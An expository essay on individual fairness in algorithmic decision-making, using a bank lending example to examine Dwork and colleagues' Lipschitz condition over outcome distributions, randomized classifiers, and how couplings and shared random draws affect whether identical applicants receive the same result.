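# Individual fairness defined over outcome distributions rather than outcomes

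## Two identical applicants and one random decision

Individual fairness requires a decision procedure to treat similar people similarly. The term comes from research on fairness in machine learning, where computer scientists and philosophers ask what standards a program should meet if it helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the requirement its best-known mathematical form, which applies to people's chances of each result rather than to the results they get. This distinction makes a difference only when a procedure decides by chance, but then it matters a good deal.

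Suppose two people apply to a bank for the same loan. They have the same income, debts and repayment history, and nothing else about them bears on whether they will repay. The bank's model computes an acceptance probability of 0.7 from each file, then decides each application by a separate random draw with that probability. It accepts the first applicant and refuses the second.

One could say that the bank treated the two applicants alike, because both files produced the same number and neither applicant had a better chance than the other. One could also say that the bank treated them differently, because only one of them got a loan, and nobody at the bank can name a fact about the other that explains why he didn't.

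Both reactions appear in the technical literature, sometimes in the same paper. Cotter, Narasimhan and Gupta (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, observe that people who take part in a lottery often consider it fair if they trust the mechanism, whatever their own result. They add that a program that decides by chance may give different answers if it handles the same case twice, which can look unfair. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, say for this reason that such programs "violate intuitive notions of fairness". The refused applicant could also cite the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, which rests on the principle that people are entitled to similar decisions unless there are reasons to treat them differently. The chapter expresses doubt that anyone would tolerate a lender who decided by flipping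 a coin.

The bank in the example differs from that lender because its 0.7 depends on the file, and a weaker file would presumably have received a lower number. But these two applicants have identical files, so any difference in their outcomes comes entirely from the draw, as it would with a coin flip.

### Chances, results and groups

An *outcome* is what a person receives, here acceptance or refusal. An *outcome distribution* lists the probability that a procedure will give a person each possible outcome. Both loan applicants have the same distribution, 0.7 for acceptance and 0.3 for refusal. If the bank could also ask for a guarantor, the distribution would include a third probability, and the three would still add up to 1.

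A *classifier* is a program that sorts cases into categories. A *deterministic classifier* always gives the same input the same outcome. For example, a lender uses one if it offers its prime rate to everyone with a credit score of at least 620, a common American cutoff according to Procaccia and de Raaij's Harvard lecture notes, *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026). A *stochastic classifier*, which many papers call a randomized classifier, assigns each input an outcome distribution and then draws the outcome from it. A deterministic classifier is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

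*Ex ante fairness* is judged by people's chances before the draw, and *ex post fairness* by their outcomes after it. The bank treated its two applicants equally ex ante and unequally ex post. The people in the dispute agree on the facts but disagree about whether to judge fairness before or after the draw.

Much of the research on fair machine learning instead concerns *group fairness*, which compares rates across groups such as men and women. The simplest version, demographic parity (also called statistical parity), requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group. Procaccia and de Raaij show that this can offer a particular person little protection. In their example, two groups of four people each have two qualified members and two unqualified ones. The classifier classifies everyone in the first group correctly and everyone in the second incorrectly. It satisfies demographic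 parity because it accepts half of each group, but it rejects every qualified person in the second group. Dwork and colleagues built similar examples and proposed individual fairness partly in response to them.

Group measures also miss the problem in the loan case. If the bank accepts 70 percent of men and 70 percent of women, it passes, however it picks the 70 percent. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* that the existing measures covered how benefits are distributed between groups but largely left out how they are distributed within one. The refused applicant's complaint is about the person next to him in the queue, who may well belong to the same group.

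### The maxim and its gaps

That complaint goes back at least to Aristotle, who in the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* traces quarrels to cases in which equals receive unequal shares, or unequals receive equal ones. The principle is usually shortened to "treat like cases alike", which Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, identifies as the idea behind individual fairness.

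Lawyers know the maxim as a demand for consistency: given the same facts, statutes and precedents, two judges ought to reach the same conclusion. Binns cites A. V. Dicey, the Victorian constitutional lawyer, who thought judges would do so by applying the rules mechanically, and Ronald Dworkin, the American legal philosopher, who allowed them more room for interpretation but still expected them to arrive at a single correct judgment. Neither view seems to allow a judge to find a case 70 percent convincing and then draw lots. Binns also notes a large literature in which scholars defend discretion and doubt that every case has one right answer. Aristotle offers a rival maxim too, that about some matters one cannot pronounce rightly in general terms. A bank manager who accepted it would want to know more about the two applicants before agreeing that they are alike.

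Critics have long called the maxim empty because it does not specify which similarities count. For example, it does not settle whether two applicants are alike if they have the same exam score but one sat the exam in a second language. The loan example avoids this problem by stipulating that its two applicants are alike in every respect that matters. But the maxim also leaves undefined what it is to *treat* two people alike, and "treatment" can mean the chance a person had or the thing that person received.

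The condition that Dwork and colleagues wrote down concerns outcome distributions, so it gives the refused applicant no grounds for complaint. It is easily confused with a condition on outcomes. Binns summarises it as a demand that sufficiently similar people receive the same outcome. Cotter and colleagues likewise credit Dwork and colleagues with the principle that similar individuals receive similar outcomes, and infer that a stochastic classifier may fail it. Researchers still use the distributional condition. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) allows the classifier's average prediction to differ only slightly between similar people, and for a yes-or-no decision that average is the probability of a yes.

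Many courts assign cases to judges at random. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues regard this as key to fair treatment because judges differ, so each case should have an equal chance of coming before any of them. If seven out of ten judges would grant bail on a given set of facts, random assignment gives the defendant a 0.7 chance of bail, the same probability as in the loan example. The textbook chapter on legitimacy, however, counts it as a form of arbitrary decision-making when an institution spreads its cases among officials who are each consistent but differ from one another, because two identical people may receive different decisions. Unlike the bank's model, which makes its random draw after all the merits have been considered, a court makes the draw first, and the assigned judge then decides on the merits and can usually explain the decision.

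### Where stochastic deciders come from

Binns remarks that most models of the kind banks use are deterministic, meaning the same file always produces the same answer. Why would anyone build one that decides at random?

Randomization is often unintended. A developer looks for the most accurate classifier that meets some constraint, such as equal acceptance rates for men and women, and the optimization produces a randomized one. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018), a standard example, turns the constrained problem into a series of ordinary classification problems in which different mistakes carry different penalties. Combining their solutions yields a randomized classifier with the lowest training error the constraint allows. Cotter and colleagues wrote in 2019 that every algorithm they knew of with a theoretical guarantee for training under non-convex constraints, such as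 fairness constraints, produced a randomized classifier.

An example from Grgić-Hlača and colleagues shows how randomness can make a decision rule both fair and accurate. Men and women must be sorted by a single threshold on a single feature, but a high value marks a good candidate among the men and a bad one among the women. One available classifier accepts half the women and no men, and another accepts half the men and no women. The only classifiers with equal acceptance rates accept everybody or nobody, and they are right half the time. Tossing a fair coin for each case to choose between the first two classifiers gives men and women the same acceptance rate, 25 percent, and raises accuracy to 75 percent. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives a similar example in which, under demographic parity, the best deterministic classifier errs in half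 of all cases and a randomized one errs in three eighths.

A cruder use of chance is to equalise error rates between two groups by randomising some decisions in the group for which the model makes fewer mistakes. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) collects the objections to this method. The people who receive random decisions are picked by chance and need not be the uncertain cases. The other group gains nothing, since its own decisions stay the same. This second objection seems decisive against the method, but it does not apply to the coin toss in the previous example, which made the classifier more accurate than any fair alternative.

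Individual fairness can require randomness. With a fixed cutoff of 620, applicants who score 619 and 620 get opposite decisions despite being almost the same. Making the probability of approval rise gradually with the score avoids this jump. The 2026 paper on strategic classification proves that in certain settings no deterministic classifier can satisfy its version of individual fairness.

Random decisions can also come from an *ensemble*, a collection of classifiers trained for the same task, if one member is picked at random for each case. If seven members in ten would accept an application, the applicant's chance of acceptance is 0.7. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, drawing on the random assignment of judges, proposed this as a way to restore the variety that is lost when one program replaces many people. They describe two classifiers that each accept half of the women, but opposite halves.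 Using either one alone determines in advance which women will be accepted. Tossing a coin between the two for each case gives every woman a chance of one half, and they suggest that one could argue this is fairer.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write an answer one piece at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece and, in ordinary use, samples one at random according to those probabilities. When the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice question, the probabilities are an outcome distribution over the options. A setting named *temperature* spreads the probabilities out or concentrates them on the most likely option, so an operator can make the model more or less random without retraining it. Unless it has switched sampling off, a bank that pastes a loan file into a prompt and asks for "accept" or "refuse" is therefore using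 a stochastic classifier, perhaps without meaning to.

### A model matched to human disagreement

In the cases so far, the randomness is a by-product or a means to accuracy. It becomes the goal under *distributional pluralism*, which aims for a model to give each answer as often as a chosen human population does. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and distinguishes it from two other ways of respecting disagreement: presenting all the reasonable answers, and adopting a particular perspective on request. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with an invented poll on car-free streets. If 50 percent of residents want many more of them, 30 percent want more with exemptions and 20 percent want no change, the model should produce those answers in those proportions. The target can also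 come from a real survey, such as one that Jo (2026) uses in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, in which 53.8 percent of American respondents called education spending a top priority and 3.9 percent opposed any increase. Sorensen and colleagues mainly had in mind simulating a population or trying out a questionnaire, where the variation is the information one wants. They add that distributional pluralism is not desirable everywhere, for instance where a model's behaviour needs tight control. If an institution matches a model to its own loan officers, who split 70 to 30 on a certain kind of file, and lets the model decide, it will decide some files of that kind one way and some the other.

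The two applicants would then be in the same position as before, except that the 0.7 would accurately reflect how human officials judge people like them. The bank could say that each applicant faced the same spread of human opinion. The refused applicant could reply that he had asked for a loan and been given an opinion drawn at random. Do equal chances satisfy the maxim that like cases be treated alike, and if they do so only in part, what is missing?

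## The definition of Dwork and coauthors, and why a random decider passes it

By the definition that Dwork and colleagues proposed, the bank treated its two applicants exactly alike. The definition starts from a set V of people and a set A of outcomes. A classifier is a mapping M that assigns each person x an outcome distribution Mx over the outcomes in A. A *similarity metric* d gives each pair of people a number d(x, y), which is 0 when no relevant difference separates them and rises as they become less alike for the decision at hand. A second function, D, gives the distance between two outcome distributions. The mapping meets the *Lipschitz condition* if, for every pair of people x and y,

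D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

A function is Lipschitz if there is a limit to how fast its output can change as its input changes. Here the outputs are people's chances, so two people's chances may differ no more than the people do. The condition sets no minimum difference, so a lender can satisfy it while giving two very different applicants the same chance.

Dwork and colleagues assume that the metric is public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. The best-known difficulty with the definition is writing down a good metric, but suppose for now that d is right. Mathematically, they require only that d is never negative, is the same in both directions, and puts each person at distance 0 from himself. Two different people may be at distance 0 from each other, as the two loan applicants are.

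### Two distances between chances

The paper offers two choices for D. The first is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, summed over all outcomes a.

Procaccia and de Raaij illustrate the condition with two users who face three possible outcomes. The first user has probabilities 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69, and the second has 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69. The absolute differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, so the distance is 0.01. If the only outcomes are yes and no, the formula reduces to the difference between the two acceptance probabilities, as Dwork and Ilvento point out in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018).

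Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the condition does not constrain a pair of people whose d is 1 or more. Dwork and colleagues count it as a weakness that someone must therefore scale the metric to fit, with similar people close to 0 and very dissimilar ones close to 1. They suggest that a relative, logarithmic distance may be better in this respect:

D_∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes a, of log max{P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a)}.

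With this distance, no outcome may be more than e^d(x, y) times as likely for one person as for the other. The distance between the outcome distributions of the two users above is about 0.095, the natural logarithm of 1.1, because the first outcome is 1.1 times as likely for one as for the other.

The two distances differ most when an outcome is rare. Suppose one applicant has a 1 percent chance of a loan and another has a 2 percent chance. The total variation distance between them is 0.01, the same as between applicants with 50 and 51 percent chances. The relative distance is 0.69 for the first pair, since one applicant's chance is double the other's, and 0.02 for the second. Dwork and colleagues prove that the relative distance is never smaller than the total variation distance, so a classifier that meets the condition with D_∞ also meets it with D_tv for the same d.

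If an outcome is possible for one person and impossible for another, the relative distance between their outcome distributions is infinite. A deterministic classifier therefore violates the relative version of the condition whenever it gives two people different outcomes, no matter how different the people are.

The relative distance comes from *differential privacy*, which Dwork had a central part in developing. It is a standard for answering questions about a database while revealing little about any single record. The database's curator randomizes the answers so that any given answer is nearly as likely from one database as from another that differs by one record. Dwork and colleagues show that differential privacy is a special case of their condition, with databases in place of people, D_∞ as the distance between distributions, and d equal to the number of differing records times a privacy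 parameter ε.

### The lender's linear program

Immediately after stating the definition, Dwork and colleagues note that some classifier always satisfies it, because a classifier can give everybody the same distribution over outcomes. A bank that accepts each applicant with probability 0.7, regardless of their file, satisfies the definition for every possible metric, and so does a bank that refuses everyone. Procaccia and de Raaij say such a classifier would probably be useless in practice, since its decisions don't depend on the data.

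Some other criterion must therefore select among the classifiers that qualify, and the paper leaves this to the *vendor*, the business that wants people classified. The vendor supplies a loss function L(x, a), which assigns a loss to giving person x the outcome a. The task is then to choose distributions, one for each person, that minimize the average expected loss while every pair of people meets the Lipschitz condition.

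This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. The unknowns are the probabilities, and the expected loss is a sum of probabilities multiplied by fixed losses. For yes-or-no decisions and total variation distance, each pair of people contributes two inequalities. One keeps x's acceptance probability from exceeding y's by more than d(x, y), and the other does the reverse. A bank with 1,000 applicants has 499,500 such pairs, which is large but manageable. Procaccia and de Raaij warn that the program becomes unmanageably large if V contains every file the bank might receive. With m yes-or-no features there can be 2^m files, which is over a million for m = 20.

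Dwork and colleagues did not trust vendors to be fair of their own accord, so they gave the job of classifying to a separate data owner. Their example, which they took from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article, is an advertising network called [x+1]. It sorted visitors to websites into 66 groups with names like "White Picket Fences", and the lender Capital One used the groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. In the fair version, the network would solve the linear program with Capital One's losses and then assign each visitor to a group by a random draw. Capital One could do whatever it liked with the result. If it sees only the group, then any rule it applies to the group, even a random one, leaves the condition intact. (This guarantee does not extend to a system that combines several classifiers, each of which looks at the person afresh.)

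### Three applicants

A small example shows the benefit of randomization. Three people, a, b and c, apply for a loan. Under the metric, a and b are 0.3 apart, b and c are also 0.3 apart, and a and c are 0.6 apart. The lender wants to refuse a and accept b and c, and it incurs a loss of 1 for each decision that differs from this.

If a deterministic classifier accepts one applicant and refuses another, the total variation distance between their outcome distributions is 1, which is more than the distance between any two of these three people. A deterministic classifier that satisfies the definition must therefore treat all three the same. Refusing them all is wrong about b and c, for an average loss of 2/3, while accepting them all is wrong only about a, for an average loss of 1/3.

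A stochastic classifier can do better by giving applicants a, b and c acceptance probabilities of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Neighbours then differ by 0.3 and the two extremes by 0.6, which are the largest differences the metric allows. The lender accepts a with probability 0.4, so its expected loss on him is 0.4. Its expected loss is 0.3 on b and zero on c, so the average is 0.7/3, or about 0.233.

| Rule | a | b | c | Meets the condition? | Average loss |
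|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the lender wants | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | 0 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.667 |
| Accept everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.333 |
| Gradual probabilities | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 | Yes | 0.233 |
| Another solution | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.233 |

No classifier that meets the condition can achieve a lower loss. The acceptance probability of b can exceed that of a by at most 0.3, so the losses on a and b add up to at least 0.7. The loss on c cannot be negative.

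As the last row of the table shows, the solution is not unique. Acceptance probabilities of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.0 give the lender the same expected loss as 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, but give a and b each a better chance. Both solutions are individually fair by the definition, and the linear program ranks them equally because it counts only the lender's losses. If the lender uses the less generous solution, b will be refused three times in ten, even though the lender wanted to accept him and could have done so every time without increasing its expected loss.

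With the same three numbers, the relative distance is too strict for randomization to help. When d = 0.3, no outcome may be more than e^0.3, or about 1.35, times as likely for one neighbour as for the other. If b is refused with probability r, then a's refusal probability can be at most 1.35r and c's must be at least 0.74r. The total loss is then at least 1 + 0.39r, which is smallest when r is 0, so the lender does best by accepting everyone. This doesn't make the relative distance a worse choice. The values of d can only be interpreted together with D, so a regulator who adopted the relative distance would presumably scale the metric differently.

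### Why a sharp cut-off fails

Dwork and colleagues introduce randomized classifiers with the words "To ensure fairness", and the three applicants illustrate why. The lender's preferred rule treats a and b as differently as possible, although they differ by only 0.3. Any cut-off does the same to two people on opposite sides of it.

Suppose that the metric counts each point of difference in credit score as 0.01. Applicants who score 619 and 620 are then at distance 0.01, but the cut-off of 620 puts their outcome distributions at distance 1. To meet the condition and still distinguish good scores from bad ones, the lender could raise the acceptance probability by 0.01 per point, from 0 at a score of 570 to 1 at 670. The decision would then be random for everyone strictly between those two scores.

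Wu and colleagues prove a general result of this kind using a looser form of the condition, |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α·d(x, x′) + β, where f(x) is an acceptance probability, α is a multiplier of at least 1 and β is a fixed allowance. They consider drawing one classifier at random from a finite family of deterministic ones and applying it to everybody, and they replace the left-hand side with the probability that the drawn classifier decides the two people differently. If at least one classifier in the family accepts some people and refuses others, the family fails for every α unless β is at least 1 divided by the number of classifiers.

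Suppose one member of the family accepts some people and refuses others. Along any continuous path of possible applicants from someone it accepts to someone it refuses, the decision must flip somewhere, so there are applicants arbitrarily close together who receive opposite decisions. In a family of ten, the draw picks this member one time in ten, so the probability of opposite decisions is at least 0.1, however small the distance d becomes. A single deterministic classifier is a family of one, and it fails for any allowance below 1. The argument assumes that the possible applicants form an unbroken range and that the metric assigns small distances to small steps along it. With a finite list of well-separated people, a deterministic classifier may pass.

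This measure is stricter than the one Dwork and colleagues used, because it compares the decisions that one drawn classifier gives to two people. The coin toss between two classifiers that accept opposite halves of the women meets the original condition, because every woman has the same chance of acceptance. But if the selected classifier decides both cases, two women on opposite sides of the dividing line will get opposite decisions. Equal chances are compatible with many joint distributions of decisions, and the Lipschitz condition does not restrict which one occurs. A finite family of classifiers still fails the original condition unless everyone has the same chance. For example, ten equally likely classifiers can produce acceptance probabilities only in steps of 0.1, so if the probabilities vary at all, some nearly identical people will have chances that differ by at least 0.1.

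*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* extends the problem to applicants who respond to the rule. In strategic classification, people can spend money or effort to change their features and get a better result, for example by taking up an activity that they think a college will like. If the institution announces a fixed threshold on a score, applicants a little below it make the changes needed to reach it, while those further down would have to spend more than acceptance is worth to them. The effective cut-off is therefore lower than the announced one. Two applicants just above and just below the effective cut-off are nearly the same, but the first changes their features and is accepted, while the second does not and is rejected. The paper proves that, for any constant, some pair of applicants has expected outcomes that differ by more than that constant times the distance between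 them. The proof requires that a change in the features always produce a large enough change in the score.

The burden on applicants is just as uneven. It is heaviest for the applicant who can only just reach the threshold, while a similar applicant who can't quite reach it bears none.

The paper's remedy is to draw the threshold at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution. Two people's results can differ only if one can reach the threshold and the other can't, and the probability of that is at most the maximum height of the distribution times the gap between their scores. Capping the height therefore enforces the condition. In an experiment on 5,000 simulated applicants based on American credit-score data, the largest ratio of outcome difference to distance fell from 4.42 under the best fixed threshold to 0.10 under the tightest cap. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum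 of 1, fell from 0.986 to 0.975.

On 18,692 law school records, where the task was to predict who would pass the bar exam, the loss in predictive performance was much larger. The loosest cap lowered the ratio from 3.16 to 0.56 and the F1 score from 0.680 to 0.587, and the tightest lowered them to 0.175 and 0.545. The ratio compares actual decisions for the fixed threshold but expected decisions for the random one. The lower ratio therefore shows an improvement only if a person's treatment means the chance he has. The experiment does not measure treatment in the sense of the decision he gets, and two neighbours may still get opposite decisions after the draw.

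Randomness helps satisfy the Lipschitz condition only if the acceptance probability varies smoothly from person to person. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) examines classifiers with fixed randomization, in which everyone between two thresholds has the same acceptance probability p. The probability jumps by p at one threshold and by 1 − p at the other. At least one of these jumps is above zero, so applicants on opposite sides of it can violate the condition, as with an ordinary cut-off.

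### Identical people and similar people

The bank's two applicants are identical in every relevant respect, so d(x, y) = 0. The condition then requires D(Mx, My) to be at most 0, and since a distance is never negative, it must equal 0. For total variation distance, the absolute differences in probability sum to 0, so every difference is 0. For the relative distance, every ratio of probabilities must be 1. In both cases, x and y have the same probability of every outcome, so Mx = My.

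Almost any procedure can guarantee that people at distance 0 get the same distribution over outcomes. Let r(x) be the part of a person's file that is relevant to the decision, and suppose that people at distance 0 have the same r. If the procedure computes its distribution from r(x) alone, by some fixed rule g, then for any x and y at distance 0, Mx = g(r(x)) = g(r(y)) = My. This holds for any fixed rule g. It could be a carefully tested model of repayment, a badly trained one, or a rule that accepts people with probability 0.9 if the loan amount is even and 0.1 if it is odd, provided that the amount counts as relevant.

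The proof requires the procedure to ignore everything outside r. A fixed stochastic classifier always gives identical inputs identical distributions, but two people at distance 0 may have different inputs. For example, a model that also uses the applicant's name may give them different chances. So may a model whose output depends on the wording of a file, if their files state the same facts in different words.

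The condition is demanding mainly for people who are similar but not identical. Dwork and Ilvento describe what they call a trivial metric, in which every distance is either 0 or 1. With total variation distance, such a metric restricts only the pairs at distance 0, and even a deterministic classifier can pass by giving the same decision to everyone within each class of equivalent people. They think such metrics are unlikely in practice. When a metric includes intermediate distances, each person's chances depend on those of everyone nearby, and the classifier's loss can grow. Dwork and colleagues prove this for classifiers that replace each person with a random stand-in from the same population, where the loss is the distance between the person and the stand-in. For some populations, every such classifier that meets the relative version of the condition has an average loss at least proportional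 to the population's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways its members can differ.

The two parts of the condition can also conflict when judged by results. With the fixed cut-off of 620, two applicants who both score 640 always get the same answer. With the gradual rule, each has a 0.7 chance of acceptance, like the applicants at the bank, so one may be accepted and the other refused. The lender has brought the chances of applicants scoring 619 and 620 closer together, but no longer guarantees the same answer to two applicants who both score 640. The definition does not count this as a loss of fairness, because the two still have the same outcome distribution.

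### The argument from equal chances

The bank can now answer the refused applicant with an argument in three premises:

1. Fairness asks that like cases be treated alike.
2. A person's treatment is the outcome distribution that the procedure assigns to them.
3. A stochastic model assigns identical inputs the same outcome distribution.

Therefore, a stochastic model treats like cases alike, at least when their inputs are identical. It meets the requirement in premise 1 even if it accepts one of two identical applicants and refuses the other.

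The argument is valid, and two of its premises are hard to dispute. Premise 1 is the old maxim, and it allows that fairness may have other requirements. Premise 3 is true by the definition of a stochastic classifier. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends mainly on premise 2. Someone who thinks a person's treatment is the outcome he receives can accept premises 1 and 3 and still conclude that the bank treated its two applicants differently.

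Dwork and colleagues adopt premise 2 in a single sentence, as the way they "interpret" the goal of similar treatment, and then move on to the choice of D. Later they discuss a scheme that shows everyone one of two loan advertisements according to the same fixed probabilities. They call it fair because "all individuals are treated identically", although some people would see the better offer and others the worse one. They give no reason in either passage to count the chance as the treatment. This is not a fault, since the paper's purpose was to build a framework, but it means the definition is not evidence for premise 2.

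The impossibility results may not supply the missing reason. They show that anyone who wants similar people to be treated nearly alike must work with probabilities, because outcomes are all or nothing. This is a good reason to randomize if one already accepts that similar chances are similar treatment. A critic who doesn't accept that could conclude instead that some people near any cut-off will be treated very differently from their neighbours, and that a lottery only changes which ones. The results also concern similar rather than identical applicants. A deterministic classifier already gives identical applicants both equal chances and equal outcomes, so the lender doesn't have to choose between the two.

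The connection with differential privacy explains why premise 2 would have seemed natural. Someone who sees a randomized answer and wants to know which of two databases produced it can only compare how probable that answer was under each, so a privacy guarantee should be about the distributions. But a loan applicant's interests, unlike the privacy of the people in a database, depend on the result of the draw, which determines whether he gets the money.

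Advertising, the paper's main example, also supports premise 2 better than lending does. Dwork and Ilvento describe systems that show advertisements to the same person repeatedly. Someone who visits a website hundreds of times, with a fresh draw on each visit, will see each advertisement about as often as its probability implies, so the distribution describes what that person gets reasonably well. An applicant whose loan depends on a single draw receives either the whole loan or nothing.

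## Equal chances and unequal results

The Lipschitz condition limits how far apart the bank's chances of accepting two applicants may be, but it doesn't limit the chance that the bank accepts one and refuses the other. That chance depends on the *joint distribution* of their outcomes, which gives the probability of every combination. Two applicants who each have a 0.7 chance of acceptance may always get the same answer, or they may get different answers six times in ten, and the bank satisfies the definition in both cases.

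### Four combinations

A yes-or-no decision about two people has four possible combinations of results. Let p and q be the two acceptance probabilities and let s be the probability that the bank accepts both people. Then it accepts only the first with probability p − s, only the second with probability q − s, and neither with probability 1 − p − q + s. The probability that their results differ is the sum of the two middle cases:

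p + q − 2s.

The definition restricts p and q, the two people's acceptance probabilities, but not s, the probability that both are accepted. If the bank makes a separate random draw for each application, s equals pq. For two people with the same acceptance probability, the chance that their results differ is then 2p(1 − p), which is 50 percent at p = 0.5, 42 percent at 0.7 and 18 percent at 0.9.

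Separate draws are only one possibility. A joint distribution that leaves each person's own chances unchanged is a *coupling*, and as *Various proofs of the Fundamental Theorem of Markov Chains* (2022) notes, two distributions generally have many. The limits on s follow from the fact that none of the four probabilities can be negative. So s is at most the smaller of p and q, and at least p + q − 1 or 0, whichever is larger. Putting these limits into the formula gives the full range:

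|p − q| ≤ probability of different results ≤ the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q.

The bank can reach either end of this range with a single random number u, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. To reach the lower end, it accepts each applicant whose acceptance probability is at least u. To reach the upper end, it compares one applicant's probability with u and the other's with 1 − u. The table shows the results for two applicants who each have a 0.7 chance of acceptance.

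| How the bank draws | Accepts both | Accepts exactly one | Refuses both | Chance that a refused applicant sees the other accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number for both | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Separate numbers | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| u for one, 1 − u for the other | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |

The refused applicant complained that the bank had accepted somebody just like him. He could never have had that complaint if the bank had used the same random number for both applicants, but every refused applicant would have it if the bank used u for one and 1 − u for the other. Yet his own chance of a loan is 0.7 in all three rows. The bank therefore can't justify the different results by its need to randomize, because it could have randomized and given both applicants the same answer without changing either one's chances.

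The lender's expected loss in the linear program of Dwork and colleagues also depends only on individual probabilities, so a vendor that minimizes it has no reason to prefer one coupling to another.

None of this arises with a deterministic classifier. If p is 0 or 1, the two ends of the range are equal and the individual probabilities determine the joint distribution.

The lender with three applicants gives them different chances, accepting a with probability 0.4, b with 0.7 and c with certainty. If it draws separately for each applicant, a and b get different results 54 percent of the time. This includes a 12 percent chance that it accepts a and refuses b, even though it favors b. If it instead compares both probabilities with one random threshold, a and b get different results 30 percent of the time. The lender then never accepts a while refusing b, because any threshold low enough for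 a is also low enough for b.

### The smallest possible disagreement

The 30 percent in the example is also the total variation distance between the outcome distributions of a and b. *Pairwise optimal coupling of multiple random variables* (Angel and Spinka, 2019) states the general theorem that, for any two distributions, no coupling can make the probability of different outcomes smaller than the total variation distance, and some coupling makes it equal to that distance. The paper traces the result to work by Doeblin in the 1930s.

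*A simple polynomial-time approximation algorithm for the total variation distance* (2022) sets out the limit on how often a coupling can give two people the same outcome. The probability that both get a particular outcome can't exceed the smaller of their individual probabilities of getting it. The probability that they agree is therefore at most the sum of these smaller probabilities over all outcomes, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance between their distributions. An optimal coupling reaches the limit for every outcome at once.

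In the earlier example, the first user's probabilities for the three outcomes were 0.10, 0.21 and 0.69, and the second user's were 0.11, 0.20 and 0.69. Taking the smaller probability for each outcome gives 0.10, 0.20 and 0.69, which add up to 0.99, so coordinated draws could give the two users different outcomes only 1 percent of the time. With separate draws, they receive the same outcome with probability 0.10 × 0.11 + 0.21 × 0.20 + 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.53, and different outcomes about 47 percent of the time. Their results are then not much more alike than two fair coin tosses, which differ 50 percent of the time, even though their distributions are almost the same.

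With total variation distance, the Lipschitz condition holds for two people if and only if some coupling of their outcome distributions gives them different outcomes with probability at most d(x, y). The condition therefore guarantees that their results could agree with probability at least 1 − d(x, y). How often they actually agree depends on how the institution draws the outcomes, which the condition does not specify.

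If identical applicants have equal chances, the probabilities don't require their results to differ. Any difference comes from how the bank carries out the draw, and a defender of the definition can point to that. But the refused applicant was complaining about the result of the draw, so he can accept that the probabilities were fair and still ask why the bank made a separate draw for each applicant.

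### More people and more outcomes

For yes-or-no decisions, using one random threshold for everyone minimizes every pair's probability of getting different decisions, given each person's chances. With three or more outcomes, it may be impossible to do this for every pair. Suppose a bank can accept an application, refuse it or ask for a guarantor. The first applicant has equal chances of acceptance and refusal, the second of acceptance and a guarantor request, and the third of refusal and a guarantor request. The total variation distance between any two applicants' outcome distributions is 1/2, so the bank could give any one pair the same outcome half the time, but it cannot do this for all three pairs at once.

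It can't do so for all three pairs. No outcome is possible for all three applicants, so at most one pair can agree on any occasion and at least two pairs must differ. The three probabilities of disagreement therefore add up to at least 2, and their average is at least 2/3. This example comes from Angel and Spinka, who write that the basic observation behind it seems to have been unknown. They prove that a large collection of people can always share a coupling in which any two of them, at total variation distance δ, get different outcomes with probability at most

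2δ / (1 + δ).

At δ = 1/2 this is exactly 2/3, so the bank's three applicants leave no room for improvement at that distance.

*The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) reaches the same formula in a setting closer to everyday administration. Two players each receive a distribution and must produce an outcome drawn from it. They share random numbers but can't communicate or see each other's distributions, and they try to produce the same outcome as often as possible. A program that reuses the same random numbers for every file, and decides each file without consulting the others, is in much the same position.

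In a method that Bavarian and colleagues credit to Thomas Holenstein, Alice and Bob go down the same random list. Each entry has an outcome, chosen with equal probability from all the outcomes, and a random height between 0 and 1. Each player stops at the first entry whose height is below their own probability for its outcome, and produces that outcome. A player who reaches an entry for an outcome with probability 0.69 has a 69 percent chance of stopping there, compared with 10 percent for an outcome with probability 0.10, so each player produces outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities.

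How often the players agree depends on the first entry at which at least one of them stops. For each outcome, the range of heights that would stop both players is as long as the smaller of their two probabilities, and the range that would stop at least one is as long as the larger. Summed over all outcomes, these lengths are 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Both players therefore stop at that entry, with the same outcome, with probability (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), so they disagree with probability at most 2δ/(1 + δ). For the two users above, the probability of disagreement is below 2 percent with this method, compared with 1 percent for the best coupling and 47 percent for separate draws.

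Identical people, for whom δ = 0, stop at the same entry every time. For similar people, the bound on disagreement is about double the minimum. Bavarian and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less for all pairs of distributions at a given distance. For yes-or-no decisions, a shared threshold reduces disagreement to δ, and neither decider needs to see the other's file.

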